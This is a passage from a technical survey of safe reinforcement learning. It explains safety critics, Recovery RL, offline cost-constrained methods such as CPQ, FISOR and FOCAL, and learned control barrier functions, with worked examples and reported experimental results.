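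| √(2δ) γ M/(1 − γ)² | Possible increase because the new policy visits other states | 1,400 M |

M is the largest average risk advantage of the new policy in any state, so nobody can calculate it before the update. Bharadhwaj and colleagues use the ceiling M ≤ 2, which makes the last term about 2,800. To bring the bound down to χ, Δ would have to exceed 28. But they also cap the critic's scores at 1, so an advantage lies between −1 and 1, and the critic can overestimate it by at most 2. That lowers the bound by at most 200, leaving it above 2,600, which gives no information because no probability exceeds 1. The cap also implies M ≤ 1, which halves the last term to 1,400 but doesn't change the conclusion.

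The bound can fall below 1 if the policy's risk changes very little. With M = 0.01, the last term is 14, and an overestimate of a little more than 0.13 is enough to bring the bound below 1. However, both M and Δ depend on the true risk, which the agent doesn't know. Smaller updates can also lower the bound enough, but with M = 1 and no overestimation, δ would have to be below about 5 × 10⁻⁹. That is two million times smaller than in the experiments, and learning would be extremely slow.

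A further theorem bounds the total number of violations, which grows no faster than the square root of the number of steps if χ shrinks over time, so four times as much training would produce at most about twice as many violations. The proof assumes that the overestimate outweighs the policy-change term in every update, so it has the same problem. The theory explains why small policy changes and overestimated risk should help, but only the experiments show how often CSC fails.

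### CSC's results in simulation

Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested CSC on five simulated tasks. In two of them, a point or a car had to reach a goal while avoiding traps, and a violation occurred only after the agent had spent 25 steps in traps. In two others, a robot arm had to push a block, without toppling it in one task and without moving it outside a marked area in the other. In the last, a four-legged Laikago robot had to walk without falling. Every method started this task with a controller that could already stand.

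The baselines were CPO, an ordinary reinforcement learning method, the same method with a penalty of 10 for each violation, and Q-ensembles, which uses 20 critics to estimate uncertainty. CSC reduced the rate of violations during training by up to 50% compared with earlier safe-exploration methods, and its reward was similar to or better than the baselines'. CPO and Q-ensembles also eventually reached violation rates near zero, so CSC's advantage was mainly in the early episodes.

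Even with χ = 0, CSC had quite a few violations at first, and its violation rate typically fell below the chosen limit only after about 500 episodes. Bharadhwaj and colleagues attribute this to errors in the untrained critic. A conservative bias can't replace data the agent has not yet collected. In the car task, adding 1,000 recorded steps labeled safe or unsafe before training reduced violations for all methods, particularly CSC.

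The experiments leave some doubt about how much the conservative term contributes. Values of α from 0.05 to 5 gave nearly the same performance, even though a hundredfold increase should alter the overestimate considerably. The filter and the limits on policy updates may account for much of the improvement.

### Tests of the learning rules by other researchers

Comparing the two critics directly requires a system whose safe states are known. Chen, Francis and colleagues (2021) used two such systems in *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision*: a double integrator, in which a point must stay within an interval on a line, and a Dubins car, which must be able to reach a circle. They trained each critic on the same data, collected by taking random actions, and checked how well its scores separated safe states from unsafe ones.

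SQRL's rule did reasonably well on the double integrator but poorly on the car, and its accuracy depended heavily on the threshold. CSC's rule did consistently worse than SQRL's. Chen and colleagues searched for the best α and chose 0.01, the smallest value they tried. A rule for learning worst-case safety values was almost perfect on both systems, but it received the distance to the boundary at every step, while the other two learned only from failures. The test covers only the learning rules. CSC normally collects its own data with a filtered policy, and conservatism may help it more there than with random data.

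*Learning Barrier Certificates* (2021) tested SQRL on four pendulum and cart-pole tasks. The best policy keeps a pole upright in one task and operates close to the safety limit in the other three. SQRL and Recovery RL, which uses the same kind of critic, had about as many unsafe episodes as plain soft actor-critic in the upright task and two of the others. In the fourth task, which rewards swinging the pole, soft actor-critic had the fewest unsafe episodes. The comparison somewhat favours soft actor-critic, because it started from a safe policy, while the other two methods started from 40,000 recorded steps that included violations. Still, SQRL's large advantage on Minitaur did not carry over to any of these tasks.

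*Learning Barrier Certificates* proposes CRABS, which had no violations in any of the four tasks. CRABS started from a safe policy and learned a dynamics model to check that the policy would stay within a certified region. The systems had only two to four state variables, and larger ones are difficult because the method needs an accurate model.

### Too much caution

A critic that overestimates risk can stop the agent from learning. In SQRL's cube task, the filter was sometimes overly cautious, which reduced both drops and performance. In CSC, a large enough α would make every action fail the test, and an agent that kept resampling would never act. Bharadhwaj and colleagues therefore limit the search to 100 actions, and acknowledge that the agent breaks the safety condition early in training as a result.

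Castellano and colleagues attribute part of the problem to discounting. They argue that it makes critics less accurate, and that users compensate with strict thresholds, which restrict exploration. They tested their undiscounted critic on a simulated pendulum that must not fall past the horizontal. The agent failed far less often during training than with a discounted critic that learned worst-case values, and the resulting policy was safe in nearly all test episodes. The discounted critic was as safe only with strict thresholds, which left the agent fewer actions to choose from. The test did not include SQRL or CSC.

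Other work keeps conservative Q-learning but reduces its pessimism. Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, train on several consecutive recorded steps at a time instead of one. This keeps the estimates closer to the value of the policy that collected the data, so they need less correction. Their agents outperformed earlier single-step methods on standard offline tasks. These tasks concern reward, and we don't yet know whether the same change would improve a safety critic.

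### Errors outside the data

SQRL's remedy for pessimism leaves the critic with little data on the actions whose danger it most needs to learn, because the filtered policy avoids them. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes this problem for a robot that handles a bag. If only a safety policy collects the data, the robot may never grasp the bag, so the critic has to evaluate actions such as dragging the bag along the table with almost no examples of them. SQRL reduces this problem during pre-training by favoring actions just below the threshold, but only for actions near the estimated boundary.

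*Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025) shows how much the number of mistakes can depend on pre-training. Its agent explores with one policy and switches to a pre-trained safety policy when an ensemble of critics predicts danger. With the best pre-trained safety policy, three training runs produced no mistakes, while the worst led to more than 25. In the cart-pole task, every mistake happened after the switch, so the agent had detected the danger too late. In a typical failure, the critics disagreed strongly beforehand, which suggests that the safety policy had little experience of those states. Disagreement could therefore serve as an early warning, but it isn't available with a single critic such as SQRL's.

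A change in the environment can cause similar errors. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) compares a critic that takes the state and the action with one that takes only the state and relies on a fixed dynamics model. When the environment differed greatly from the model, the state-only critic sometimes intervened needlessly and sometimes missed an imminent failure. The state-action critic, which takes the same inputs as the critics in SQRL and CSC, was more robust. With noisy actions, though, its advantage was small and appeared only at low noise levels.

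Training the critic in advance also helped in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026), where a simulated vehicle chooses among options, or short routines of several actions, and a critic estimates the risk of each one. On a large map with a forbidden military zone, an agent with a pre-trained critic had almost no violations. An agent that learned its critic during the task still had 87% fewer violations than an unconstrained baseline and 83% fewer than a baseline that used a Lagrange multiplier.

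## How Recovery RL uses a separate policy to return to safety

When SQRL rejects an action, the agent samples a replacement from the same policy, which may propose almost only dangerous actions. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) instead switches to a second policy trained only to reduce risk.

Recovery RL uses two policies because reward and safety often conflict. If a robot has to cross a tight passage, entering it leads to more reward, but staying out is safer. A single policy that optimises a weighted sum of both objectives has to compromise, and its behaviour depends heavily on the weight. In Recovery RL, the task policy maximises only the reward, and the recovery policy minimises only the estimated risk.

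### Switching between the two policies

At each step, the task policy proposes an action a_task in the current state s. A safety critic, which learns from the same Bellman equation as SQRL's, scores the proposal. The robot then executes

a_task, if Q_risk(s, a_task) ≤ ε

a_rec, if Q_risk(s, a_task) > ε

where a_rec comes from the recovery policy. The critic checks a new proposal at the next step, so the task policy regains control as soon as one of its proposals passes. Because the critic takes the action as an input, the switch can happen before the robot does anything dangerous. With a critic that scored only states, the robot would have to reach an unsafe state first.

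As in SQRL, the discount and the threshold ε determine how early the critic can warn of danger. In the maze experiment below, with a discount of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.15, even a perfect critic would give only two steps of warning before a certain collision. With the physical robot's discount of 0.55 and threshold of 0.05, it would give five steps. A higher discount gives earlier warnings, but Thananjeyan and colleagues found that if it is too high, high scores spread so far from the obstacles that the critic no longer separates safe states from unsafe ones.

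Thananjeyan and colleagues describe on their project page how the two policies interact in the maze. Early in training, the task policy repeatedly steers the robot straight toward the goal despite the walls in the way, and the recovery policy turns it back, so the robot moves back and forth. Later the robot reaches the goal with occasional recoveries, and by the end of training it rarely needs them.

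### Recording failures on purpose

Recovery RL starts from recordings that include constraint violations, whereas SAVED starts from demonstrations without any. The recordings let the critic learn about failures before the task policy takes its first action, and they do not have to show the robot completing the task. A person can also make these failures milder than accidental ones. Thananjeyan and colleagues give the example of gently tipping over a glass so that the robot does not have to learn by knocking it off the table.

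For the navigation tasks and the physical robot, the researchers started the robot in various places and steered it towards the nearest obstacle. For the block tasks, a simple controller moved the gripper towards the target block and added random noise to its commands near the block, which made blocks likely to topple.

| Task | What the robot must do | Recorded transitions | Transitions with a violation |
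|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | Reach a point without hitting obstacles | 8,000 | 455 |
| Navigation 2 | The same, among different obstacles | 8,000 | 778 |
| Maze | Cross to the far corridor without touching a wall | 10,000 | 1,163 |
| Image Maze | Cross a shorter maze using only camera images | 20,000 | 3,466 |
| Object Extraction | Lift out a red block without tilting any block by 15° | 20,000 | 363 |
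| Object Extraction, moving obstacle | The same, while avoiding a moving arm | 20,000 | 896 |
| Surgical robot | Move the tool to within 2 mm of a target without touching obstacles | 6,000 | 649 |

The results exclude these violations, but on a real robot they still take time and may cause wear. In an earlier version of the robot test, collecting 10,000 transitions took about three hours.

Thananjeyan and colleagues train the critic and the recovery policy on the recordings before online learning, then keep updating both with the robot's own experience. However, runs steered into obstacles give many examples of entering danger but few of returning to safety. In *SEVI*, Shithil and Liu (2026) address this by having a person steer the robot from near-failure states back to safety. They train their recovery policy on 150 such trajectories for each simulated task and 200 for a physical robot,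 then leave it unchanged.

### Why the task policy trains on the action it proposed

Suppose a robot faces a wall with its goal on the other side, and its reward is the negative distance to the goal. The task policy proposes driving forward, but the recovery policy backs away instead. If the action is recorded as "back away" in the task policy's training data, the data contain no information about driving forward from this spot. The estimated value of driving forward can then stay high, and the task policy may keep proposing it.

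Thananjeyan and colleagues therefore record the action as "drive forward", together with the reward and next state that backing away produced. The task policy then learns that proposing to drive forward here takes the robot further from the goal, so it becomes more likely to choose a detour. In effect, it learns in an environment with different dynamics, where any proposal above the threshold has the consequences of the recovery action. The critic and the recovery policy still train on the executed action, because they have to learn its physical consequences.

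In the Object Extraction task, Recovery RL rarely succeeded without this relabelling. But with relabelling, the task policy's values are correct only while the recovery policy is available. Driving into the wall seems to waste only a little time, because the recovery policy always prevents the collision. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes the same limitation for a formal safety check that replaces unsafe actions. It concludes that the check must stay on after training, because the agent never has to learn to avoid these actions.

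The altered environment also changes as the critic and recovery policy learn. An old record may show the result of a recovery action that the current recovery policy would no longer choose. Thananjeyan and colleagues say that standard results about policy learning apply only if the recovery mechanism stays fixed after pre-training. They give no formal guarantee for the method they test.

Researchers disagree about which action to record. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends that the critic learn from the executed action, and not only from the unsafe proposed action. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) suggests that the executed action may suit off-policy methods, which can learn from any policy's data, while the proposed action should suit on-policy methods, which learn from the current policy's own data. Recovery RL's task policy uses soft actor-critic,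 an off-policy method, so by this advice it should record the executed action.

In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) say that relabelling makes sense for Recovery RL's off-policy learning but biases on-policy updates. Their on-policy method computes the policy gradient only from steps where the task policy was in control, but still counts rewards during recovery towards the total. They prove that this gives an unbiased gradient for the combined behaviour of the two policies. In three simulated walking and running tasks, their agent, using a ready-made recovery controller, fell 21 to 255 times less often during training than standard PPO.

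*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) argues that relabelling does not fully solve the problem. Early in training, the critic may let through some unsafe actions that bring high rewards, and the task policy can get stuck proposing them. *RECREG* gives every rejected action a value of zero, which is the lowest possible value under its assumption that rewards are never negative. In Recovery RL's navigation tasks, the reward is a negative distance, so zero would be the highest possible value and the rule would work only if the rewards were shifted.

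Not every system has this problem. Shithil and Liu store the executed action, and their robot still learned to insert a USB connector, succeeding in 83% of test attempts. Its task policy also trained on 50 successful demonstrations throughout, which may have taught it better actions than the ones the critic rejected.

### Two ways to choose a recovery action

The model-free recovery policy is a neural network that maps a state directly to an action. Since the critic is also a neural network, training can calculate how a small change in the action would change the predicted risk, and adjust the policy to lower that risk. The trained policy chooses actions quickly, but it can learn to choose actions that the critic wrongly predicts are safe.

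The model-based version uses model predictive control (MPC) with learned dynamics. For tasks with few state variables, the dynamics model is PETS, the ensemble of five networks that SAVED also uses. For images, it predicts compressed latent states. The planner looks for the action sequence that solves

minimise E[ Q_risk(s₀, a₀) + Q_risk(s₁, a₁) + … + Q_risk(s_H, a_H) ]

With PETS, the planner samples 400 sequences in each of five rounds and fits the next round's sampling distribution to the best 40. The horizon H ranges from 5 to 15 steps, depending on the task.

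Recovery RL's planner ranks plans only by a safety estimate, whereas SAVED ranks them by task cost and uses its safety estimate as a terminal constraint. Recovery RL can therefore always choose a plan, even in a state where a terminal constraint would reject every one. This is useful in an emergency, but the chosen plan may still be unsafe. Because the objective leaves out task cost, it would be a poor way to control the robot the rest of the time. The sum of the steps' scores is not a probability, because a single predicted collision raises the scores of several steps before it.

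Adding up the critic's scores along a path can correct some of its mistakes. Suppose pushing left would topple a block, but the critic scores that action only 0.1 and backing away 0.3. The model-free policy would learn to push left. The planner also simulates the next two steps, which score 0.7 and 0.8 after pushing left and 0.2 and 0.1 after backing away. The totals are 1.6 and 0.6, so the planner backs away. This works only if the dynamics model predicts the right states and the critic scores most of them correctly.

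### Results in simulation and on a surgical robot

Thananjeyan and colleagues compared Recovery RL with unconstrained soft actor-critic and five methods that train one policy for both reward and safety. One of the five subtracts a fixed penalty for each violation. The other four add the critic's score to the training objective in different ways, and one of them, SQRL, also filters actions. These four and Recovery RL all used a critic pre-trained on the same recordings, so the experiment mainly tests how best to use a critic.

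Each method's score was its number of successes during online training divided by its number of constraint violations, with 1 added to each count to avoid division by zero. Over ten runs per method, Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times as high as the next best method in the six simulated tasks. The comparison methods often completed the task about as many times but with many more violations.

Both types of recovery policy beat the earlier methods in all four navigation tasks. In the two Object Extraction tasks, only MPC recovery had a clear advantage. In the version without a moving obstacle, it had the most successes and the fewest violations. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that planning compensates better for errors in the critic. However, MPC recovery used a discount of 0.85 and a threshold of 0.35 in that task, while model-free recovery and the earlier critic-based methods used 0.75 and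 0.25. With an accurate critic, MPC recovery's settings give six steps of warning before an inevitable violation instead of four, which may account for part of its advantage.

Recovery RL did less well with the moving obstacle. It succeeded less often than the most successful method and did not learn a good solution faster than the others.

In the physical test, a da Vinci surgical robot had to guide its tool around 3D-printed obstacles using images from an overhead camera. Recovery RL, with model-free recovery, achieved a ratio of successes to violations three times that of the next best method. The test compared it with only two other methods, unconstrained learning and a Lagrangian method, with three runs each. In a second task, the robot had to avoid an invisible zone, and Recovery RL again outperformed both, with more successes and fewer violations.

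The first version of the paper reported advantages of 2 to 80 times in simulation and 12 times on the robot, larger than those in the May 2021 revision by Thananjeyan and colleagues. Its simulated results came from three runs per method instead of ten, so the later simulation figures are more reliable. The robot figures are not directly comparable, because the 12-fold advantage came from the task with the invisible zone.

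Other researchers have reported less favourable results. On a set of simulated driving tasks, *SafeRL-Kit* (2022) found that Recovery RL reduced safety costs less than well-tuned Lagrangian methods, probably because of errors in the critic. In the LS3 navigation experiment, adding Recovery RL to soft actor-critic roughly halved the success rate. Recovery RL's performance therefore seems to depend strongly on the task and the quality of the critic.

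### How much the recorded failures contribute

To find out which parts of the method matter, Thananjeyan and colleagues removed them one at a time in the Object Extraction task. Recovery RL performed much worse without pre-training on the recordings. Stopping the online updates of the critic and recovery policy lowered performance much less. The recordings therefore already contained most of the information about toppling blocks that the critic and recovery policy needed. This may not hold if the task policy later reaches states that the recordings do not cover.

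The method also performed well with 1,000 recorded transitions instead of 20,000, but its performance fell significantly with fewer than 1,000. If violations were as common in the smaller set as in the full one, 1,000 transitions contained only about 18 violations. This is encouraging for a physical robot, although a more complex task may need more varied recordings than a single type of accident in one scene.

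Recovery RL also needed less tuning than the methods that weigh safety against reward. In Object Extraction, the results of those methods changed considerably with the penalty weight. For a given discount, Recovery RL completed the task with fairly few violations over a range of thresholds.

### Late warnings and weak recoveries

When a violation happens, either the critic failed to trigger the recovery policy or the recovery policy failed to prevent the violation. Thananjeyan and colleagues measured how often the recovery policy was already active when violations occurred.

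| Task | Active with model-free recovery | Active with MPC recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 83% | 86% |
| Object Extraction | 95% | 98% |
| Object Extraction, moving obstacle | 55% | 27% |
| Image Maze | 72% | 58% |
| Surgical robot | 0% | Not tested |

In every violation on the surgical robot, the critic failed to detect the danger, so a better recovery policy would not have helped. In the maze and in Object Extraction without the moving obstacle, the critic usually detected the danger. The figures for the other two simulated tasks are less certain. In the first version of the paper, the recovery policy was active in at most 19% of violations in Image Maze and at least 83% of violations in Object Extraction with the moving obstacle.

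A violation can occur during recovery because the recovery policy chose badly or because the critic triggered recovery too late. In the earlier example, a car at 3 m/s needs 3 m to stop. If the critic triggers recovery 3.5 m from the wall and the car still crashes, the recovery policy chose badly. If the critic triggers recovery at 2.5 m, no recovery policy could have prevented the crash. The table counts both as violations with recovery active, as Thananjeyan and colleagues acknowledge. In a simulator, one could tell them apart by returning to the moment of the switch and searching for any sequence of actions that avoids the violation.

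Late warnings are a plausible cause in the maze, where the settings allow at most two steps of warning. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that a robot could call a human supervisor if a good recovery policy is hard to learn, but that would work only if the warning came early enough for the person to react.

Later experiments show that either the trigger or the recovery policy can be the weak point. Shithil and Liu kept the recovery policy fixed and changed only the critic and the trigger. Their critic estimates the risk and how well its training data support that estimate, and recovery starts if either the risk or the uncertainty is too high. Three-hour training sessions on the USB task averaged 35 unsafe events with an ordinary critic and 15 with the new critic and trigger. When the new critic used only its risk estimate, there were 32, so most of the improvement came from responding to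 uncertainty.

The new system detected danger only about two steps earlier on this task, in episodes of up to 120 steps. But under familiar conditions it recognised 82% of unsafe trajectories, compared with 58% for the ordinary critic, so missed warnings were probably a bigger problem than late ones. These results come from three runs per method. The advantage was smaller in a simulated nut-and-peg task, where unsafe events fell by 13%.

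Daneshmand and colleagues provide evidence that recovery can be unreliable. In their experiments, recovery starts when the robot leaves a region chosen by an engineer, not when a learned critic's estimate triggers it. On a simulated four-legged robot called Ant, 8.7% of recovery attempts ended in a fall, more than 40 times the rate on a simpler running robot. Some of those falls may have been unavoidable when recovery began, but the difference shows that a recovery controller's performance can vary greatly between robots.

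### Which policy's risk the critic should estimate

In Recovery RL, the critic estimates the risk of an action assuming the robot then continues with its usual mixture of task and recovery actions. Goodall and Belardinelli argue that this causes unnecessary interventions. Suppose that after some action, the usual mixture would lead to a violation 20% of the time, but the recovery policy alone could keep the robot safe. Ignoring discounting, a risk threshold of 0.15 would still block the action.

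Goodall and Belardinelli's method, RECREG, scores each action as if the recovery policy took over permanently after it. This permits more actions, but the small risks accepted at each step can add up over an episode, so RECREG divides the allowed risk among the steps. Dividing a 5% allowance equally over 100 steps leaves 0.05% per step, which they describe as typically too cautious. They also propose a less strict rule that subtracts only the immediate risk taken at each step from the remaining allowance.

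If the scores are exact and the recovery policy is safe enough from every starting state, the total probability of a violation provably stays within the allowance, whatever the task policy does. In simulated tasks small enough to store a separate value for each state and action, RECREG met its safety target in almost all cases. The exceptions were mainly in the larger environments, where the estimates were less accurate. Recovery RL and the other comparison methods met the target less consistently and often earned less reward when they did.

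## How safety values are learned from a fixed dataset

Recovery RL first trains its critic on recorded failures, then keeps training it on the robot's own experience, which can correct early errors. An offline method has only a fixed dataset, so its errors remain at least until the robot first acts.

### Limiting the average cost

*Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Zhan and Zhu, 2021) proposed CPQ, which maximises reward while keeping the expected discounted cost below a limit l. Xu and colleagues point out that this limit can conflict with a rule that the policy must stay close to the recorded behaviour, although combining the two is the obvious offline approach. If half the recorded actions are unsafe, a policy that matches the data is unsafe too, and deleting the unsafe runs also deletes much of the high-reward behaviour.

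CPQ instead treats unfamiliar actions as if they were unsafe. Its cost critic Q_c minimises

E[ (Q_c − target)² ] − α E_unfamiliar[ Q_c ]

The first term is the ordinary Bellman error on recorded steps. The second raises the predicted cost of unfamiliar actions, which CPQ detects with a variational autoencoder trained on the recorded ones. The reward critic Q_r then ignores any reward that lies beyond an action with too high a predicted cost:

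target for Q_r(s, a) = r + γ Q_r(s′, a′), if Q_c(s′, a′) ≤ l

target for Q_r(s, a) = r, if Q_c(s′, a′) > l

Cutting off future reward discourages an action only if rewards are never negative, which Xu and colleagues assume.

The tests of CPQ used three simulated walking and running robots, with a limit on average motor torque. An average is a sensible measure here because wear adds up over time. The dataset for each robot had two million recorded steps, half from a safe policy and half from a policy that earned more reward but exceeded the limit. CPQ earned more reward than two offline methods with Lagrange multipliers and stayed within the limit.

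A limit on average cost is less suitable for falls and collisions. If the limit is 10 unsafe steps per episode, a robot that falls in 1% of episodes and then lies on the ground for 900 steps passes, because its average is 9. A robot that crashes in every episode also passes if a collision costs 1 and ends the episode. CPQ applies the same kind of test to single actions, so it can accept an action with a 1% chance of a cost of 900. Xu and colleagues prove only that the critic's estimate of the cost falls below the limit once training converges.

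Keswani and colleagues later ran CPQ on 26 simulated tasks with public datasets. It met the cost limit on 12 of them, but on all 12 its reward was close to or below that of the worst recorded run.

### The worst-case safety value

An average can hide a rare disaster, but a maximum cannot. Let h(s) be positive if state s breaks a limit and at most zero otherwise. (PECTS, described earlier, uses the opposite sign, as do several of the papers below.) The worst-case safety value is the largest h the agent will meet if it acts as safely as possible:

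V_h(s) = min over policies of max( h(s₀), h(s₁), h(s₂), … ), starting from s₀ = s

If V_h(s) is at most zero, some policy can satisfy the limits forever.

For the car approaching a wall, let h be how many metres the car is past the wall, so h is negative in front of it. Stopping from speed v takes v(v − 1)/2 metres, so at distance d the value is v(v − 1)/2 − d. At 3 m/s and 3.5 m from the wall, the value is −0.5, because the car can stop half a metre short. At the same speed and 2.5 m from the wall, it is +0.5, even though the car has not hit the wall yet.

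The largest future h occurs either now or later, which gives a recursive equation for a deterministic system:

V_h(s) = max{ h(s), min_a V_h(s′) }

At 3 m/s and 2.5 m, braking takes the car to 2 m/s with 0.5 m left, where the value is 0.5. Holding speed leads to a value of 3.5. The smaller value, 0.5, is larger than the current h of −2.5, so the equation returns 0.5 again. The continuous-time version of this calculation is called Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. Control engineers usually solve it on a grid with a known model, which becomes impractical beyond a few state variables.

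Like the undiscounted critic of Castellano and colleagues, this equation has false solutions, including some that mark every state as unsafe. The usual remedy is a discount:

V_h(s) = (1 − γ) h(s) + γ max{ h(s), min_a V_h(s′) }

This version has only one solution, but the sign of the value no longer means exactly what it did in the original. Keswani and colleagues set h to −1 in safe states and 25 in violations, following an earlier method called FISOR (2024). If a violation is certain to happen in n steps, the value is 26γⁿ − 1. With γ = 0.99, this is positive only up to 324 steps ahead, so the agent would class a state as safe if an unavoidable violation were further away than that. With 1 in place of 25, the limit would be 68 steps.

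When h takes only two values, the discounted value is also closely related to a safety critic. If transitions are random, training averages over the possible next states, so the value becomes 26p − 1, where p is the discounted probability of a violation. A value of zero corresponds to p = 1/26, or 3.8%, so an action with a 3% chance of an immediate crash and no later danger would count as safe. "Worst-case" therefore refers to the worst moment of a run, not the worst random outcome. The value differs from SQRL's critic mainly in that p assumes the safest possible behaviour afterwards rather than the policy's usual behaviour.

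### Finding the safest action without trying new ones

The main difficulty is that taking the minimum over actions tends to select actions that are missing from the dataset and whose danger the network underestimates. Averaging over the recorded actions avoids this, but the learned value then estimates the danger of acting as the data collector did.

FISOR uses expectile regression, a compromise between an average and a minimum. One network, Q_h(s, a), estimates the hazard value of recorded actions. A second network, V_h(s), learns from the loss

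|ω − 1(u > 0)| u², with u = Q_h(s, a) − V_h(s)

where 1(u > 0) is 1 if u is positive and 0 otherwise. With ω = 0.9, an error has a weight of 0.9 if the recorded action is safer than V_h and 0.1 if it is more dangerous. V_h therefore settles towards the safer recorded actions, and training never evaluates an unrecorded one.

When the car is moving at 3 m/s and is 3.5 m from the wall, braking has a hazard value of −0.5 and holding speed has a hazard value of 2.5, so the correct value of the state is −0.5. The table shows what V_h would be after training on different mixtures of the two actions.

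| Share of recordings that brake | Ordinary average | ω = 0.9 | ω = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | −0.2 | −0.47 |
| 10% | 2.2 | 1.0 | −0.25 |
| 0% | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

If the dataset contains no examples of braking in a state, that state looks unsafe at any ω. This error is on the cautious side, but the robot may lose a useful route. A very high ω recovers rare good actions, but it relies on a few estimates that may be wrong. Q_h first averages over chance for each action, and V_h then gives more weight to the safer actions. This order prevents a lucky outcome from counting as a good choice.

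### Turning hazard values into a policy

FISOR trains its policy to maximise reward in states where V_h is at most zero, and to reduce the violation in all other states. The policy is a diffusion model, which produces an action by removing noise from random numbers in many small steps. It learns by copying recorded actions, each weighted by exp(A/T), where A is the action's estimated advantage and T is a temperature. If T is 0.5, overestimating A by 1 multiplies the weight by 7.4, so a few errors can dominate an update. Programs usually cap the weights, but then all actions that reach the cap get the same weight.

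Keswani and colleagues change this step in their method, FOCAL. Its policy is a decoder that turns the state and a vector of random latent numbers into an action in a single pass. For each recorded action a and the decoder's reconstruction â, training minimises

‖a − â‖² − λ_r Q_r(s, â), if the critics rate the state and action as safe

‖a − â‖² + λ_h Q_h(s, â), if they rate both as unsafe

Each update moves the policy along the gradient of the reward estimate or the hazard estimate while keeping it close to the actions in the dataset. Keswani and colleagues prove that the variance of this update grows in proportion to the variance of the critic's errors, whereas it grows exponentially if the update uses uncapped exponential weights.

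When the robot acts, FOCAL generates 16 candidate actions, narrowing their spread around typical behaviour as V_h approaches zero. This is the "latent feasibility guidance" in the paper's title. FOCAL then discards candidates with Q_h above zero and executes the remaining one with the highest estimated reward. If none remain, it executes the candidate with the lowest Q_h. On a navigation task with a simulated car, adjusting the spread reduced the average cost to 0.80 times the limit, compared with 1.36 to 1.63 times the limit with a fixed spread.

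Both FISOR and FOCAL met the average-cost limit on all 26 tasks. FOCAL earned more reward on two of the three groups of tasks. On eight tasks with balls, cars, drones and four-legged robots, for example, it scored 0.54 and FISOR 0.39, on a scale where 1 is the reward of the best recorded run. On nine driving tasks, their rewards were almost equal, but FOCAL's average cost was 70% of the limit and FISOR's was 25%. FOCAL's clearest advantage is speed, as it completed 1,000 simulated steps in 1.4 seconds, compared with about 18 for FISOR.

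Keswani and colleagues also checked the hazard critic against what happened later in each episode. On the three tasks where violations occurred, the critic had rated as safe 12.5% to 25.7% of the actions before or during a violation. Across all five tasks they checked, it rated as unsafe 9% to 32% of the actions in safe stretches. Some of these disagreements reflect what the policy did afterwards rather than an error in rating the action. Even so, a policy can meet an average-cost limit with a critic that misses many dangerous moments.

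### Barrier functions and unfamiliar states

FOCAL chooses among a few candidates. A control barrier function, which PECTS used to reject unsafe plans, also makes it possible to calculate the smallest correction to a proposed action. With the sign convention used here, a barrier function B is at most zero in the safe set, and the continuous-time form of the PECTS condition is

dB/dt ≤ −αB

A system that starts with B at or below zero and always meets this condition never leaves the safe set.

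For many robots, the effect of an action on the motion is linear: ds/dt = f(s) + g(s)a. The condition is then linear in the action too, and a safety filter can solve a quadratic programme at every step:

minimise ‖a − a_ref‖²

subject to ∇B(s) · ( f(s) + g(s)a ) ≤ −αB(s)

Here a_ref is the proposed action and ∇B is the slope of B. Suppose B = −0.4 and α = 1, so B may rise by 0.4 per second. The proposed steering would raise B by 1.0 per second, and each unit of steering to the left reduces that rate by 2. The filter therefore steers 0.3 units further left, just enough to bring the rate down to 0.4. If the proposed action already meets the condition, the filter leaves it unchanged.

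In *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism*, Tabbara and Sibai (2025) train a barrier function B on recorded states labelled safe or unsafe. The loss pushes B below zero in safe states and above zero in unsafe ones, and penalises recorded safe steps that break the barrier condition. They add a penalty modelled on conservative Q-learning. From each safe state, the program samples random actions, uses a learned dynamics model to predict where they lead, and raises B at the predicted states, especially where B is lowest. The other loss terms keep B low near the recorded data, so the penalty mainly makes unfamiliar states look dangerous.

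In a simple two-dimensional navigation task, filters trained with and without the penalty both prevented every collision. The penalty helped when the robot had to navigate from overhead images. A policy that imitated the recordings collided in 36% of runs with no filter, 6% with an ordinary learned barrier and none with a barrier trained with the penalty. The success rates were 98%, 68% and 86% respectively, so filtering still reduced performance. Each figure comes from 50 runs, so a true collision rate of up to about 6% could plausibly have produced no collisions.

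A badly learned filter can make policies less safe than they would be without one. In a simulated swimming task with a speed limit, the ordinary barrier raised the average cost of five policies from 1.49 to 2.34 times the allowed amount. With the penalty, the average cost fell to 0.59 times the allowed amount. Tabbara and Sibai offer no formal guarantee for their filter.

### V-OCBF: a barrier trained on future danger

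Tayal, Tayal and colleagues (2025), in *V-OCBF*, train the barrier on the discounted reachability equation, so that B also rises in states that lead to a violation later. For a recorded step from s to s′,

target for B(s) = (1 − γ) h(s) + γ max{ h(s), B(s′) }

The target uses only the recorded next state, so it contains no minimum over actions. An expectile loss compensates by giving weight τ to errors where the target is safer than B and 1 − τ to the others. Unlike FISOR, V-OCBF has no separate Q_h to average over random outcomes first, so a high τ favours lucky outcomes as well as good actions. Tayal and colleagues acknowledge this weakness.

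The quadratic programme also needs f and g. V-OCBF learns them as neural networks by minimising the error in the predicted next state:

‖ s′ − ( s + ( f(s) + g(s)a ) Δt ) ‖²

Training the barrier does not involve this model, since that would require predictions for unrecorded actions. At each step of deployment:

1. A policy trained to imitate the recordings proposes an action.
2. The filter computes B, its slope, f and g at the current state.
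3. The quadratic programme finds the closest action that meets the barrier condition. If the robot's action limits make this impossible, the programme may exceed the condition by an amount δ, for a penalty of λδ².
4. The robot executes the result.

In the first test, a simulated car moving at constant speed had to steer around a circular obstacle. The dataset contained 1,500 runs of 500 steps each, with random steering.

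| Method | Episodes without a violation | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 48.9% | 20.5 |
| Imitation with Tabbara and Sibai's filter | 93.6% | 49.7 |
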